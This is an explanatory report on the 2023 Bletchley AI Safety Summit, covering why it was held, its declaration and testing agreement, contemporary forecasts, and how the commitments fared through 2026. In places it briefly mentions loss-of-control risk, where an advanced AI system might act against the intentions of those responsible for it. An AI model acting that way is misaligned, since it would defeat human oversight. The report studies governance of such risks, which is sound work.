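# What people expected of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit, and what it had delivered by 2026

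## What was the Bletchley summit and what did it announce?

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first summit of governments on AI safety. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI's opportunities and risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new AI models. Britain also launched a government institute to run such tests, commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks, and announced that South Korea and France would host further meetings.

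The summit was held at Bletchley Park, which is now a museum. Perrigo (2023), in the TIME magazine report *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, attributed the choice of venue to its symbolism. Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked there against Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and their machines were forerunners of the programmable computer.

### Why Britain called a summit in 2023

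OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT almost a year before the summit. Its popularity, Perrigo wrote, renewed interest in the once marginal view that AI could sooner or later threaten humanity's existence, and led governments to ask whether and how to regulate the technology. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training large AI systems. In May Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the three companies his government considered the most advanced in the field.

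Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from the previous week, in which dozens of experts had compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. Sunak argued that no country could deal with the problem alone. The government also made a case for Britain as host, saying that it ranked third in AI behind the United States and China and that leaving the EU had freed it to act faster.

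Sunak gave a further reason when the summit closed. Until then only the companies that built new models had tested their safety, and he did not want governments to let them "mark their own homework", as he put it in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit's focus to two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The organisers acknowledged that misinformation, bias and mass automation were also risks, but thought they were better handled by existing international bodies and national policies.

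### What "frontier AI" meant

The summit's subject was frontier AI, which the organisers defined as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition is relative to the best current models, a model as strong as OpenAI's GPT-4, the best publicly available in November 2023, would no longer qualify once better ones appeared.

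*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published a week before the summit, gave examples of frontier AI. At the time, the term meant mainly large language models, which learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text and pick up other abilities as they do. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard all ran on such models. The paper left out AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the image generator DALL·E 3, because each is powerful at only one kind of task. It also described AI agents, programs that take long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The agents of 2023 failed at most tasks, according to the paper.

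The introduction and the declaration also covered "narrow" systems, which are built for a specific task, if their capabilities were dangerous enough. Officials conceded in a later paper that people in the field dispute the term "frontier AI".

### The five objectives

The UK government published its objectives on 4 September 2023. In plain words, it wanted the participants to:

- agree on what the risks of frontier AI are, and that they call for action;
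- set up a way for countries to go on working together after the summit;
- work out what individual organisations, above all the companies building the models, should do to make them safer;
- find subjects for joint research, including ways to measure what models can do and new standards for governing them;
- show how safe development would let people around the world benefit from AI.

These were goals, and modest ones in legal terms. Officials did not list a treaty or a common set of rules among them.

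### Who came, and how the two days differed

Matt Clifford, an investor who helped lead the preparations as one of Sunak's two representatives, said in October that he expected around 100 people. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), he planned a roughly even split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, and attributed the low number to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

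The final guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven multilateral organisations, including the United Nations. Half of the companies and related organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

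The invitation to China was the most disputed. Members of Sunak's party objected, and his predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounted. Sunak did not withdraw the invitation, and Chinese representatives attended.

Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan opened the first day, King Charles sent a video message, and a broad mix of delegates then split into roundtables. There were eight, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society such as election disruption and bias. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. Ministers, executives and campaigners could argue with one another in these discussions.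 The public could watch the keynote speeches online, but the roundtables were private.

The roundtables' chairs included a Canadian minister, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the head of an American think tank. The organisers published each table's conclusions the same day in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants at the table on misuse concluded that models of GPT-4's level made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to do harm. Those at the table on loss of control saw no existential risk in current models and too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They also mentioned a possible pause in some development. Participants at the table on developers, which Donelan chaired, agreed that companies' own safety policies could not replace government standards and regulation.

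The second day was much smaller. Sunak led two sessions, which The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described beforehand. In the first, a few governments and international bodies were to discuss their priorities for the next five years, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. US Vice President Kamala Harris, Italy's prime minister Giorgia Meloni, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and UN secretary-general António Guterres came to Bletchley for the day. The second session brought in the companies and some academics and civil society representatives to decide what to do in the coming year, above all about testing. Donelan meanwhile met her counterparts from other countries to agree next steps.

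China was not on the published list of participants in the testing talks or in the leaders' group photograph. But its science ministry said Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a high-level meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain declined to explain why China was not listed.

### Twenty-seven countries or twenty-eight?

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) ends with an official list of the European Union and the 28 countries that attended: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

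Perrigo instead counted delegates from 27 governments, and LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks 'early enough'* (2023) also said Sunak was hosting representatives of 27 countries. Neither explained the figure, but it matches the guest list of 31 October. That list omits Britain, as the host, and Chile. It includes New Zealand, which did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024, and puts the European Commission under multilateral organisations.

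Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the declaration in 2023, but official documents count them differently. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), opens by referring to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", but later counts the EU separately. A note under the declaration extends the word "countries" to international organisations. The country list attached to the announcement of the scientific report adds Mexico.

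### What came out of it

The summit had five main outputs.

- The Bletchley Declaration, of 1 November. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic harm, and resolved to cooperate on understanding and managing the risks.
- A statement on safety testing, of 2 November. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) supported testing the next generation of models both before and after release, with governments taking part in the work.
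- The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had announced it the week before, and at the summit the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team with £100 million of initial funding, into this permanent body.
- A "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it.
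- Two further meetings. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France to host the next one in person a year later.

Governments and companies also made smaller announcements around the summit. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, published their safety policies shortly before it. Britain and several partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. On the first day, Harris announced the United States' own AI Safety Institute in a speech in London.

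### Evaluation and pre-deployment testing

A safety institute, in Britain's sense of the term, is a government body that examines advanced AI models and works on better ways to examine them. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous.

The trade association techUK (2024) listed "human uplift" evaluations among the institute's methods, along with red teaming, in which experts try to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how well a model acts on its own with tools. A human uplift evaluation could test whether a new chatbot would help an amateur break into a computer network. Testers could have two groups of beginners attack the same practice network, but let only one group use the chatbot. If that group gets much further, the chatbot gives real help to attackers.

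In pre-deployment testing, a government body tests a chatbot before the company releases it. The timing matters because the company can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. It has fewer options afterwards, and the roundtable on leaps in capability noted that no one can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has made it openly available.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained why the state should test AI models. Outsiders could not check the results of companies' tests of their own models, and tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper also said that evaluations have no pass mark, and that the institute would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release a model. It warned that a test might miss some of what a model can do.

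### The legal status of the outputs

None of these outputs was legally binding. UKTN (2023) noted this at the time about both the declaration and the companies' agreement to independent tests, and the wording supports it. In the declaration, the countries "resolve" to cooperate. The UK government's testing statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), says that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing. Neither text sets a penalty or gives anyone the power to enforce it.

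The other outputs created no obligations for companies either. The UK institute had staff and money, but it was not a regulator and depended on developers for access to their models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's report to summarising existing research, with no policy recommendations. South Korea and France had offered to host meetings, but a later government in either country could change the plans.

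According to the UK government, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and some suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Participants agreed to discuss these ideas again at the meetings in South Korea and France.

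## What did people expect it to achieve?

By late October 2023 the British government was no longer seeking international rules on AI from the summit, and few outsiders thought it would produce any. Some critics expected vague principles and photo opportunities. Others thought the summit could start regular meetings between governments, open new models to official testing, or lead to an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate science for governments.

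British officials mostly set goals for what the summit should achieve. Most forecasts of what it would achieve came from researchers, journalists and campaigners.

### How the government's ambitions shrank

Five days after announcing the summit, Sunak (2023) told an industry audience in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals. He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". His office had released that line, the best known, in advance in the UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*.

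Journalists took this as an offer to host a global regulator, as in The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*. According to reports collected in Improve the News' *Britain to host first global AI safety summit*, Sunak also planned to argue for a global AI watchdog when he met President Biden. The watchdog would have been based in London and resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear materials.

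The government published five objectives for the summit in September. They included a "forward process" for international cooperation, which could have meant almost anything from an annual meeting to a new organisation, but they did not mention a regulator. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, repeated the objectives on X on 10 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit* (2023).

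In October The Guardian saw a draft agenda that raised the possibility of an "AI Safety Institute" through which countries could work together. Clifford played the idea down. According to Greenberg's *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov’s AI Safety Summit*, he wrote on X that most countries would want to develop their own ability to evaluate frontier models. His forecast implied many national testing bodies instead of a shared one.

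A WIRED preview, which AIPressRoom republished in October, gave a slightly different account. Two people who knew of the discussions said that Sunak would pitch the institute to the other attendees, and that Britain would also propose a register of frontier models. Developers would give governments early access for red teaming. The magazine doubted that the companies would agree. Most of the large American ones had already signed a safety pledge with the White House, and WIRED saw no clear reason for them to give valuable information to a British body as well.

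In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) set out his final list of aims on 26 October. He would push for the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, and propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the attending countries and organisations, to publish a report on the state of AI science. He would also deepen Britain's partnerships with companies and other governments, with the "ultimate goal" of working together to make sure AI systems were safe before their release. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

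Sunak said in the speech that leading the world in safe AI would attract more jobs and investment to Britain.

Officials were meanwhile negotiating the wording of the summit's declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that Sunak wanted other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He got the word "catastrophic" into the declaration.

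The government's aims had therefore narrowed in under five months from a possible global regulator in London to a statement, a panel and some partnerships. The summit fell far short of what Sunak had talked about in June, but it did well against the aims he set out in his speech a week before it opened.

### What researchers thought possible

GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford that studies how to govern AI, held a small expert workshop on the summit before the government had published detailed aims. No officials took part in organising it, and participants could not attribute remarks to one another. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, summarised the ideas in July. They sorted them into six possible outcomes:

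- Governments could make joint statements and commitments. As a minimum, they could agree that extreme safety risks were a global priority.
- They could take first steps towards new international institutions, which might do research, set standards, audit models or help countries reach agreements.
- Britain could show off its own policies and encourage other countries to copy them. The examples included a system for evaluating models and plans for licensing them.
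- AI companies could make promises that commercial pressure would otherwise discourage, such as spending a minimum share of their resources on safety, or pausing development if an evaluation gave a certain result.
- Officials, companies and the public could come to understand the risks better, along with the options for governing them.
- Participants could commit to yearly summits, and to expert working groups in between.

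Garfinkel and Heim listed these as possibilities and did not say how likely each was. But the list was specific enough to check afterwards, and Heim did so in November.

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, was more willing to predict. Its *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's October speech, said the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework. It gave three reasons. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, were competing to develop AI. Unlike nuclear and space technology in their early days, AI was being built mostly by private companies, so any rules would have to bind them too. And the international institutions founded after 1945 were already struggling with older problems.

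It said the summit could still succeed by starting a process that might eventually lead to some kind of governance. It suggested that an early sign of success would be a country with AI strength similar to the UK's agreeing to host the next summit. A partnership with a host that had little AI capacity would also be encouraging.

The think tank also considered existing bodies that governments might imitate. Some experts argued that an AI version of the IAEA would have a harder job than the original, because the inputs to AI are less distinctive than the materials for nuclear power. Another model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which monitors the rules that countries enforce at home and certifies those that meet international standards. A small group of countries could do the same for AI, then restrict trade in AI with everyone outside the group. Chatham House did not predict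 that either model would come out of Bletchley. It linked the summit most directly to the possibility that the UK institute could be the forerunner of a body like the IPCC, with independent experts from many countries advising governments on the pace and risks of AI.

At a Chatham House panel a week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio also supported an IPCC-like organisation, but he did not want governments to wait for it. He argued that treaties take much longer than national rules, so countries should begin with small steps they could carry out quickly. His first example was a register of the largest models and the computing power used to train them. He thought governments could track this computing power fairly easily, because about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips and fewer than a handful could train the most advanced systems. A government could then refuse or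 withdraw permission if a system was unsafe.

This would have been much stronger than anything governments agreed at Bletchley, and Bengio did not predict that they would adopt it there. He expected the summit to encourage countries to invest in research, since nobody yet knew how to measure many of the harms or make an AI system reliably behave as intended.

Another panellist, Francine Bennett, was then head of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. She thought the summit's focus on frontier AI was too narrow, and that British regulators needed more capacity to deal with the algorithms already in use. But she also thought the summit could do some good by starting a discussion of how to evaluate models before release and monitor them afterwards.

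### Whether China's presence would help

The boldest claim from the GovAI workshop, made by several participants, was that Bletchley might be the only chance to include China in productive global talks on governing AI. Garfinkel and Heim explained the reasoning in some detail.

They thought global governance of AI would probably fail without China. If a major AI power did not adopt responsible safety policies, every other country would be less secure, and American limits on advanced chip sales would probably only delay China's most dangerous models. Yet other forums for governments to discuss AI tended to exclude China. It did not belong to the G7 or the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies, and the UN, which did include it, might move too slowly.

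They also saw a drawback in waiting for a later summit. China would be more likely to accept international rules it had helped to write, and the opportunity was "fleeting" because China's AI policy was still flexible in 2023 but would become less so as it drafted regulations at home.

At least one participant disagreed, arguing that China's presence could deter other guests, lead to more arguments, and make people less frank on some subjects. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller groups could still meet separately, which would reduce these problems but not remove them.

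Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, had the opposite worry at the Chatham House panel, that China might not come, leaving a "cosy room" of American technology companies that all knew one another. Users of Manifold, a website for betting on future events, thought this unlikely. In markets David had set up there, the listed probability was 81% that Britain would invite China and 2% that China would decline.

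Sunak claimed victory on this point when the summit closed. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he recalled that some people had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature did refute the second group, but it could not settle the first group's objection, which was mostly about whether Britain ought to invite China.

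It also could not settle whether the chance was really fleeting. If China joined later talks on frontier AI, Bletchley was a useful opportunity but not the only one.

### What the sceptics predicted

Keegan McBride, who taught AI and government at the Oxford Internet Institute, made one of the clearest negative forecasts. In *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* (29 September 2023), he wrote that the summit was unlikely to lead to "any meaningful or long-lasting international commitments".

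He had three main reasons. First, he thought the organisers were too concerned with existential risk, partly because of the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Second, existing efforts such as the Global Partnership on AI had achieved little, and he saw no reason for a new forum to do better at a time of international rivalry. Third, Britain was a minor player beside the United States and China, which had most of the companies able to build frontier models. He suspected that inviting China had made Biden less likely to come.

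The White House had already obtained promises from leading AI companies to test their systems before release, inside and outside the company. McBride also asked how much the summit would add if the same companies made a similar promise at Bletchley, a question many later commentators passed over. This was a stronger argument than his one about existing forums, since the failure of one such effort is not much evidence that another will fail.

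Critics within Sunak's own party expected even less, according to the WIRED preview on AIPressRoom. Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP and former culture secretary, expected countries to agree on only "the broadest of principles". The article also included the charge that the summit was "government by photo op". Wright's forecast is easy to check against the text of the declaration, but the photo-op charge is harder to test because a summit can be good publicity for a prime minister and still have lasting effects.

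More than 100 organisations and individuals objected to the guest list and agenda in an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, organised the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, and NEN printed it in full. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation.

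Critics called the summit "a missed opportunity". They argued that it was closed and focused too much on speculation about remote risks from systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules. They wanted action on harms that people were already suffering, such as being fired or unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm, or being policed on the basis of unreliable crime predictions. They also wanted affected communities to have an equal say in the work that followed.

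The Morning Star's *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a 'missed opportunity'* reported this complaint on the eve of the summit. PoliticsHome also reported campaigners' view that the opportunity had been "bungled" because of the summit's limited scope. It included a warning from the think tank IPPR that relying on companies to regulate themselves would put unwarranted trust in them.

Much of the letter criticised decisions that the organisers had already made, so later events could not prove that part right or wrong. But the letter also implied a forecast that a summit on these terms would do little about present harms and would give large companies a strong influence over what came next.

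The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) reported similar fears among people from smaller technology firms. Hector Zenil, the founder of a healthcare startup, warned that people would see the event as a misleading marketing exercise if big companies dominated it. Natalie Cramp, who ran a data company, feared that dramatic threats would draw attention away from more mundane ones. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, said Sunak's hope that the new institute would prompt international agreements was unrealistic.

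Some people in the article were more hopeful. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, saw a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for Britain to become an AI superpower. Victor Botev, a co-founder of another AI company, thought Britain could set a direction for the rest of the world as long as it did not rush a decision for the sake of a headline.

### Forecasting sites, and a dispute over the word "meaningful"

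One of David's markets on Manifold, which had 25 traders, listed a 6% probability that the summit would lead to an international institution for governing AI. That fits Chatham House's view that new rules were out of reach, though 25 traders is a small sample.

On Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, 43 people forecast whether top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". This was a central point of disagreement between optimists and sceptics. The question resolved as No.

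Heim called the summit a success. In a review that Mowshowitz reproduced, he compared the results with the six outcomes from the GovAI workshop. He counted the Bletchley Declaration as a joint statement from governments, and the British and American safety institutes, which planned to work together, as the beginnings of international institutions. Companies had published their safety policies, the British government had released a paper on the risks, two more summits were planned, and China had attended. He was unsure only about the spread of British policies, and hoped that regulation would come next.

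Heim's test and the Metaculus question's could give different results from the same facts. Heim checked whether something had appeared under each of his headings, while the question required commitments to be concrete and meaningful. A company could publish a detailed safety policy without promising to do anything new, which might pass Heim's test but not the question's.

Heim was also lenient in places. Participants in his workshop had discussed the beginnings of new international institutions, but he counted two national ones. Mowshowitz called cooperation between Britain and the United States the "lowest of low-hanging fruit". The workshop's examples of company promises had included pausing development after a worrying evaluation, but Mowshowitz thought only Anthropic, and to some extent OpenAI, had done anything meaningful in their policies.

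The No was a judgement, made after the summit, about what counted as meaningful. It does not show that the 43 forecasters had expected the summit to fail. Someone who thinks voluntary promises can change behaviour might have answered Yes. The best way to settle the dispute is to look at what the companies and governments did afterwards.

### The first verdicts, in November 2023

Much of the early praise and criticism contained predictions about the following years. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, announced four wins in posts that Mowshowitz quoted: countries had agreed that AI posed significant risks, companies had agreed to let governments test their next models, other governments would join in the testing, and the next two summits had hosts. He also predicted that the UK institute would evaluate the next generation of models.

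Hogarth said that these had been the summit's four goals all along. But the five published objectives had mentioned evaluating models only as a subject for joint research, and his list closely matched what the summit had achieved. Sunak had talked about testing before release in his October speech, though, so Hogarth did not invent the testing goal afterwards.

Opinions of the declaration ranged from moderate approval, as in Meyer's (2023) *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, to contempt. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the text as a jumble of platitudes that added nothing to older agreements. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

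Mowshowitz thought the declaration was about as good as anyone could reasonably have expected, and said he would have been thrilled by it six months earlier. But he was disappointed that it did not mention existential risk, and that Sunak had stopped mentioning it too. The campaign group ControlAI had the same complaint, whereas the open letter's signatories thought the summit was dwelling too much on human extinction.

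The testing agreement raised higher hopes. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough" and said it had set the world on a path to lower risks. But it wrongly attributed the testing commitment to 28 governments, when only ten countries and the EU had made it with the companies.

The Lowy Institute also thought the testing agreement might have more substance than the declaration. It said this would depend on whether the government could start testing soon enough to be useful and whether the companies would actually cooperate. It also asked what would happen with China and Chinese companies, which were outside the agreement.

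The Spectator's *Sunak’s AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023) argued the day after the summit that, because no one could enforce a voluntary agreement, the government had to keep the companies on its side and many more summits would be needed before anyone knew whether the deal meant anything. It also noted that Sunak now spoke of separate British and American institutes, although he had earlier proposed a single one, and took this as a sign that Washington would not follow Britain's lead.

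PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, welcomed testing before release but argued that governments would eventually need rules that applied before training began.

Supporters of the summit often valued the future meetings more than anything in its texts. Mowshowitz was willing to call it a success because South Korea and France had promised to host later summits. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described Bletchley as "more a conference than a summit". But he thought it had produced the outlines of a framework for governing AI, and a community of officials and experts who would meet again in South Korea and then in France in 2024. He believed such dates matter because governments and large technology companies are bureaucracies, which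 work to deadlines.

Martin was less sure that the participants agreed about the problem. Some worried most about extreme dangers and others about missing out on AI's benefits, and he expected their polite disagreement to continue at later meetings.

Robert Trager, who directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had hopes for the scientific report that Bengio would chair. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety*, he said that it could play a role similar to the IPCC's. Chatham House had imagined the UK institute becoming an IPCC-like body, and Sunak had talked about a panel of experts. These are different routes to a similar result, so one forecast could prove right even if another proved wrong.

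Matthew Gill thought Sunak had done well, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run. He argued that two weeks earlier, the summit's results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". This is useful evidence of how low expectations had been, although Gill was recalling them after he knew the result.

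He was much gloomier about Britain, whose influence on AI he thought might already have peaked, because South Korea and France were taking over the summits and most of the leading companies were American. He also thought voluntary research arrangements could quickly turn into legal requirements in the United States and Europe. The Lowy Institute similarly expected more direct regulatory effects from Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, or from the EU's planned AI law than from anything agreed at Bletchley.

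Mowshowitz ended his review by writing that in five years people might remember the summit as a turning point or might think that nothing important had happened, and that neither would surprise him. His forecast excluded no outcome, so nobody can score it for accuracy.

### The forecasts and their tests

These are the forecasts most open to checking. Where the original wording was loose, the test picks out the part that evidence can settle.

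| Date in 2023 | Who | Forecast | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Workshop participants, in Garfinkel and Heim | The summit may be the only chance to include China in productive global talks. | Did China join later government talks on frontier AI? |
| Before the summit | Traders in David's market | There is a 6% chance that the summit leads to an international institution for governing AI. | Does such an institution exist, and did the summit lead to it? |
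| 29 September | McBride | The summit is unlikely to lead to meaningful or long-lasting international commitments. | Did governments or companies change what they did because of a promise made there, and did the change last? |
| October | Clifford, in Greenberg | Most countries will want their own ability to evaluate frontier models. | How many of the 28 countries set up a government body to do this? |
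| October | Wright, on AIPressRoom | Countries will agree on only the broadest principles. | Does the declaration contain any specific duties? |
| 26 October | Chatham House | The summit will not deliver an international regulatory framework. | Did governments agree on common, binding rules there? |
| 26 October | Chatham House | The summit can start a continuing international process. | Did governments go on meeting, with hosts other than Britain? |
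| 26 October | Chatham House | The UK institute could be the forerunner of a body like the IPCC. | Did an independent international body of experts grow out of it? |
| 26 October | Sunak | Leadership in safe AI will bring Britain more jobs and investment. | Can anyone trace new investment to Britain's work on safety? |
| 30 October | Open letter, in NEN | The summit will neglect present harms and favour large companies. | Did the summit and later meetings act on these harms, and who had a say? |
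| Early November | Hogarth, in Mowshowitz | The UK institute will evaluate the next generation of models. | Did companies give it access to new models, and was this before release? |
| November | Trager, in University of Oxford | The scientific report can play a role similar to the IPCC's. | Do governments from many countries support the report and use its findings? |
| November | Martin, in Blavatnik School of Government | The new policy community will meet in South Korea and then in France in 2024. | Did both meetings take place, and when? |
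| November | Gill | British influence on AI may already have peaked. | Did Britain have more or less effect on later agreements? |
| November | Gill | Voluntary arrangements could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe. | Did either make them compulsory, and how soon? |
| November | Lowy Institute | The American order or the EU law will have more direct regulatory effects than the summit. | Which of them created duties for companies? |

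### How to judge a forecast

The table leaves out Sunak's wish to make Britain the home of AI regulation, the five objectives and the proposal for an expert panel, because these were goals rather than predictions. Failing to achieve them would be a failure by the government, but it wouldn't show that anyone had predicted wrongly.

Each forecast from before the summit needs two judgements: one for 2 November 2023, when the summit closed, and one for December 2026. A promise to test models might look impressive on the first date and turn out to be empty by the second. Forecasts that people made after the summit need only the later judgement. There are four possible verdicts:

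- Held: the predicted event happened, or the event that the forecaster ruled out did not.
- Partly held: some of it happened, or it happened late or in a weaker form. Martin expected the French meeting in 2024, for instance, and France held it in 2025.
- Failed: events went against the forecast.
- Cannot be judged: the wording is too vague, the evidence is secret or missing, or it is too early to tell.

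Many forecasters wrote that something "could" or "may" happen, and such a claim is not false just because the event did not happen. Here, "failed" means only that the event did not take place. The forecaster may still have been right to raise the possibility. Similarly, if no international institution appears, traders who gave it a 6% chance were right to think it unlikely, but one case cannot show whether 6% was the correct number.

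A forecast about the summit's effects counts as correct only if the summit also helped bring about the predicted event. A law that a country was already drafting in October 2023 would not count in the summit's favour, even if it passed afterwards.

Chatham House, for example, forecast a continuing process. On 2 November 2023 two countries had promised to host further meetings but none had taken place, so the verdict for that date is "partly held". Governments then met in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and they plan to meet in Geneva in June 2027. The series began with the invitations announced at Bletchley, so the link to the summit is clear, and the verdict for December 2026 is "held".

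That verdict covers only whether governments continued to meet, which is the test in the table. Chatham House also hoped the process would eventually lead to some form of international governance. Governments could meet every year without getting any closer to that, so progress depends on what they agreed at the meetings and whether they kept to it.

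## Did the agreement on AI's dangers last?

The Bletchley Declaration is still in place, and New Zealand joined it in 2024. But governments have almost stopped repeating its warning in their joint texts. Ministers made the warning more precise in Seoul in May 2024. The countries that signed in Paris in February 2025 mentioned hardly any dangers, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. The declaration that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in 2026 doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul, and by late 2026 its president was discussing limits on AI directly with the US president.

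### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Much of the declaration is about AI's benefits, human rights and the needs of developing countries. The passages on frontier AI cover its dangers, including loss of control, as well as companies' responsibilities and cooperation between governments.

In the UK government's official text, the signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They did not define "catastrophic" or give an example of a catastrophe. The sentence is also only about what might happen, so a government could sign without thinking a catastrophe likely.

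The Bletchley Declaration mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do something its makers did not want, and they might not be able to stop it. The phrase takes up half a sentence, next to the risk of deliberate misuse. Still, 28 governments had endorsed an idea that was marginal before ChatGPT.

The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. But they only "encouraged" developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which left each company a lot of room to decide what to publish.

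Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They would study the risks together, but each country would write its own policies, which could differ. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The closest thing to a deadline in the text was that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

British ministers described the result more grandly. A press release from the UK government (2023) said the declaration had established "a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI". Eight days later, in a statement on the UK Parliament website, ministers called that understanding "initial". The declaration's signatories had put "building" a shared understanding on their future agenda, so they evidently did not think they had fully reached one.

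### What they left out

The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "extinction" or "existential". "Catastrophic" could cover anything from a very damaging cyberattack to the end of humanity, which made the text easier to sign for governments with quite different beliefs. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence that governments agreed about how much harm AI could do.

The declaration also sets no thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which someone has to act, for instance by delaying a model's release. Leaders and company heads discussed the idea on the second day, though. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) lists how to define thresholds among the hardest questions at the final closed session, in which Cuéllar's organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, took part.

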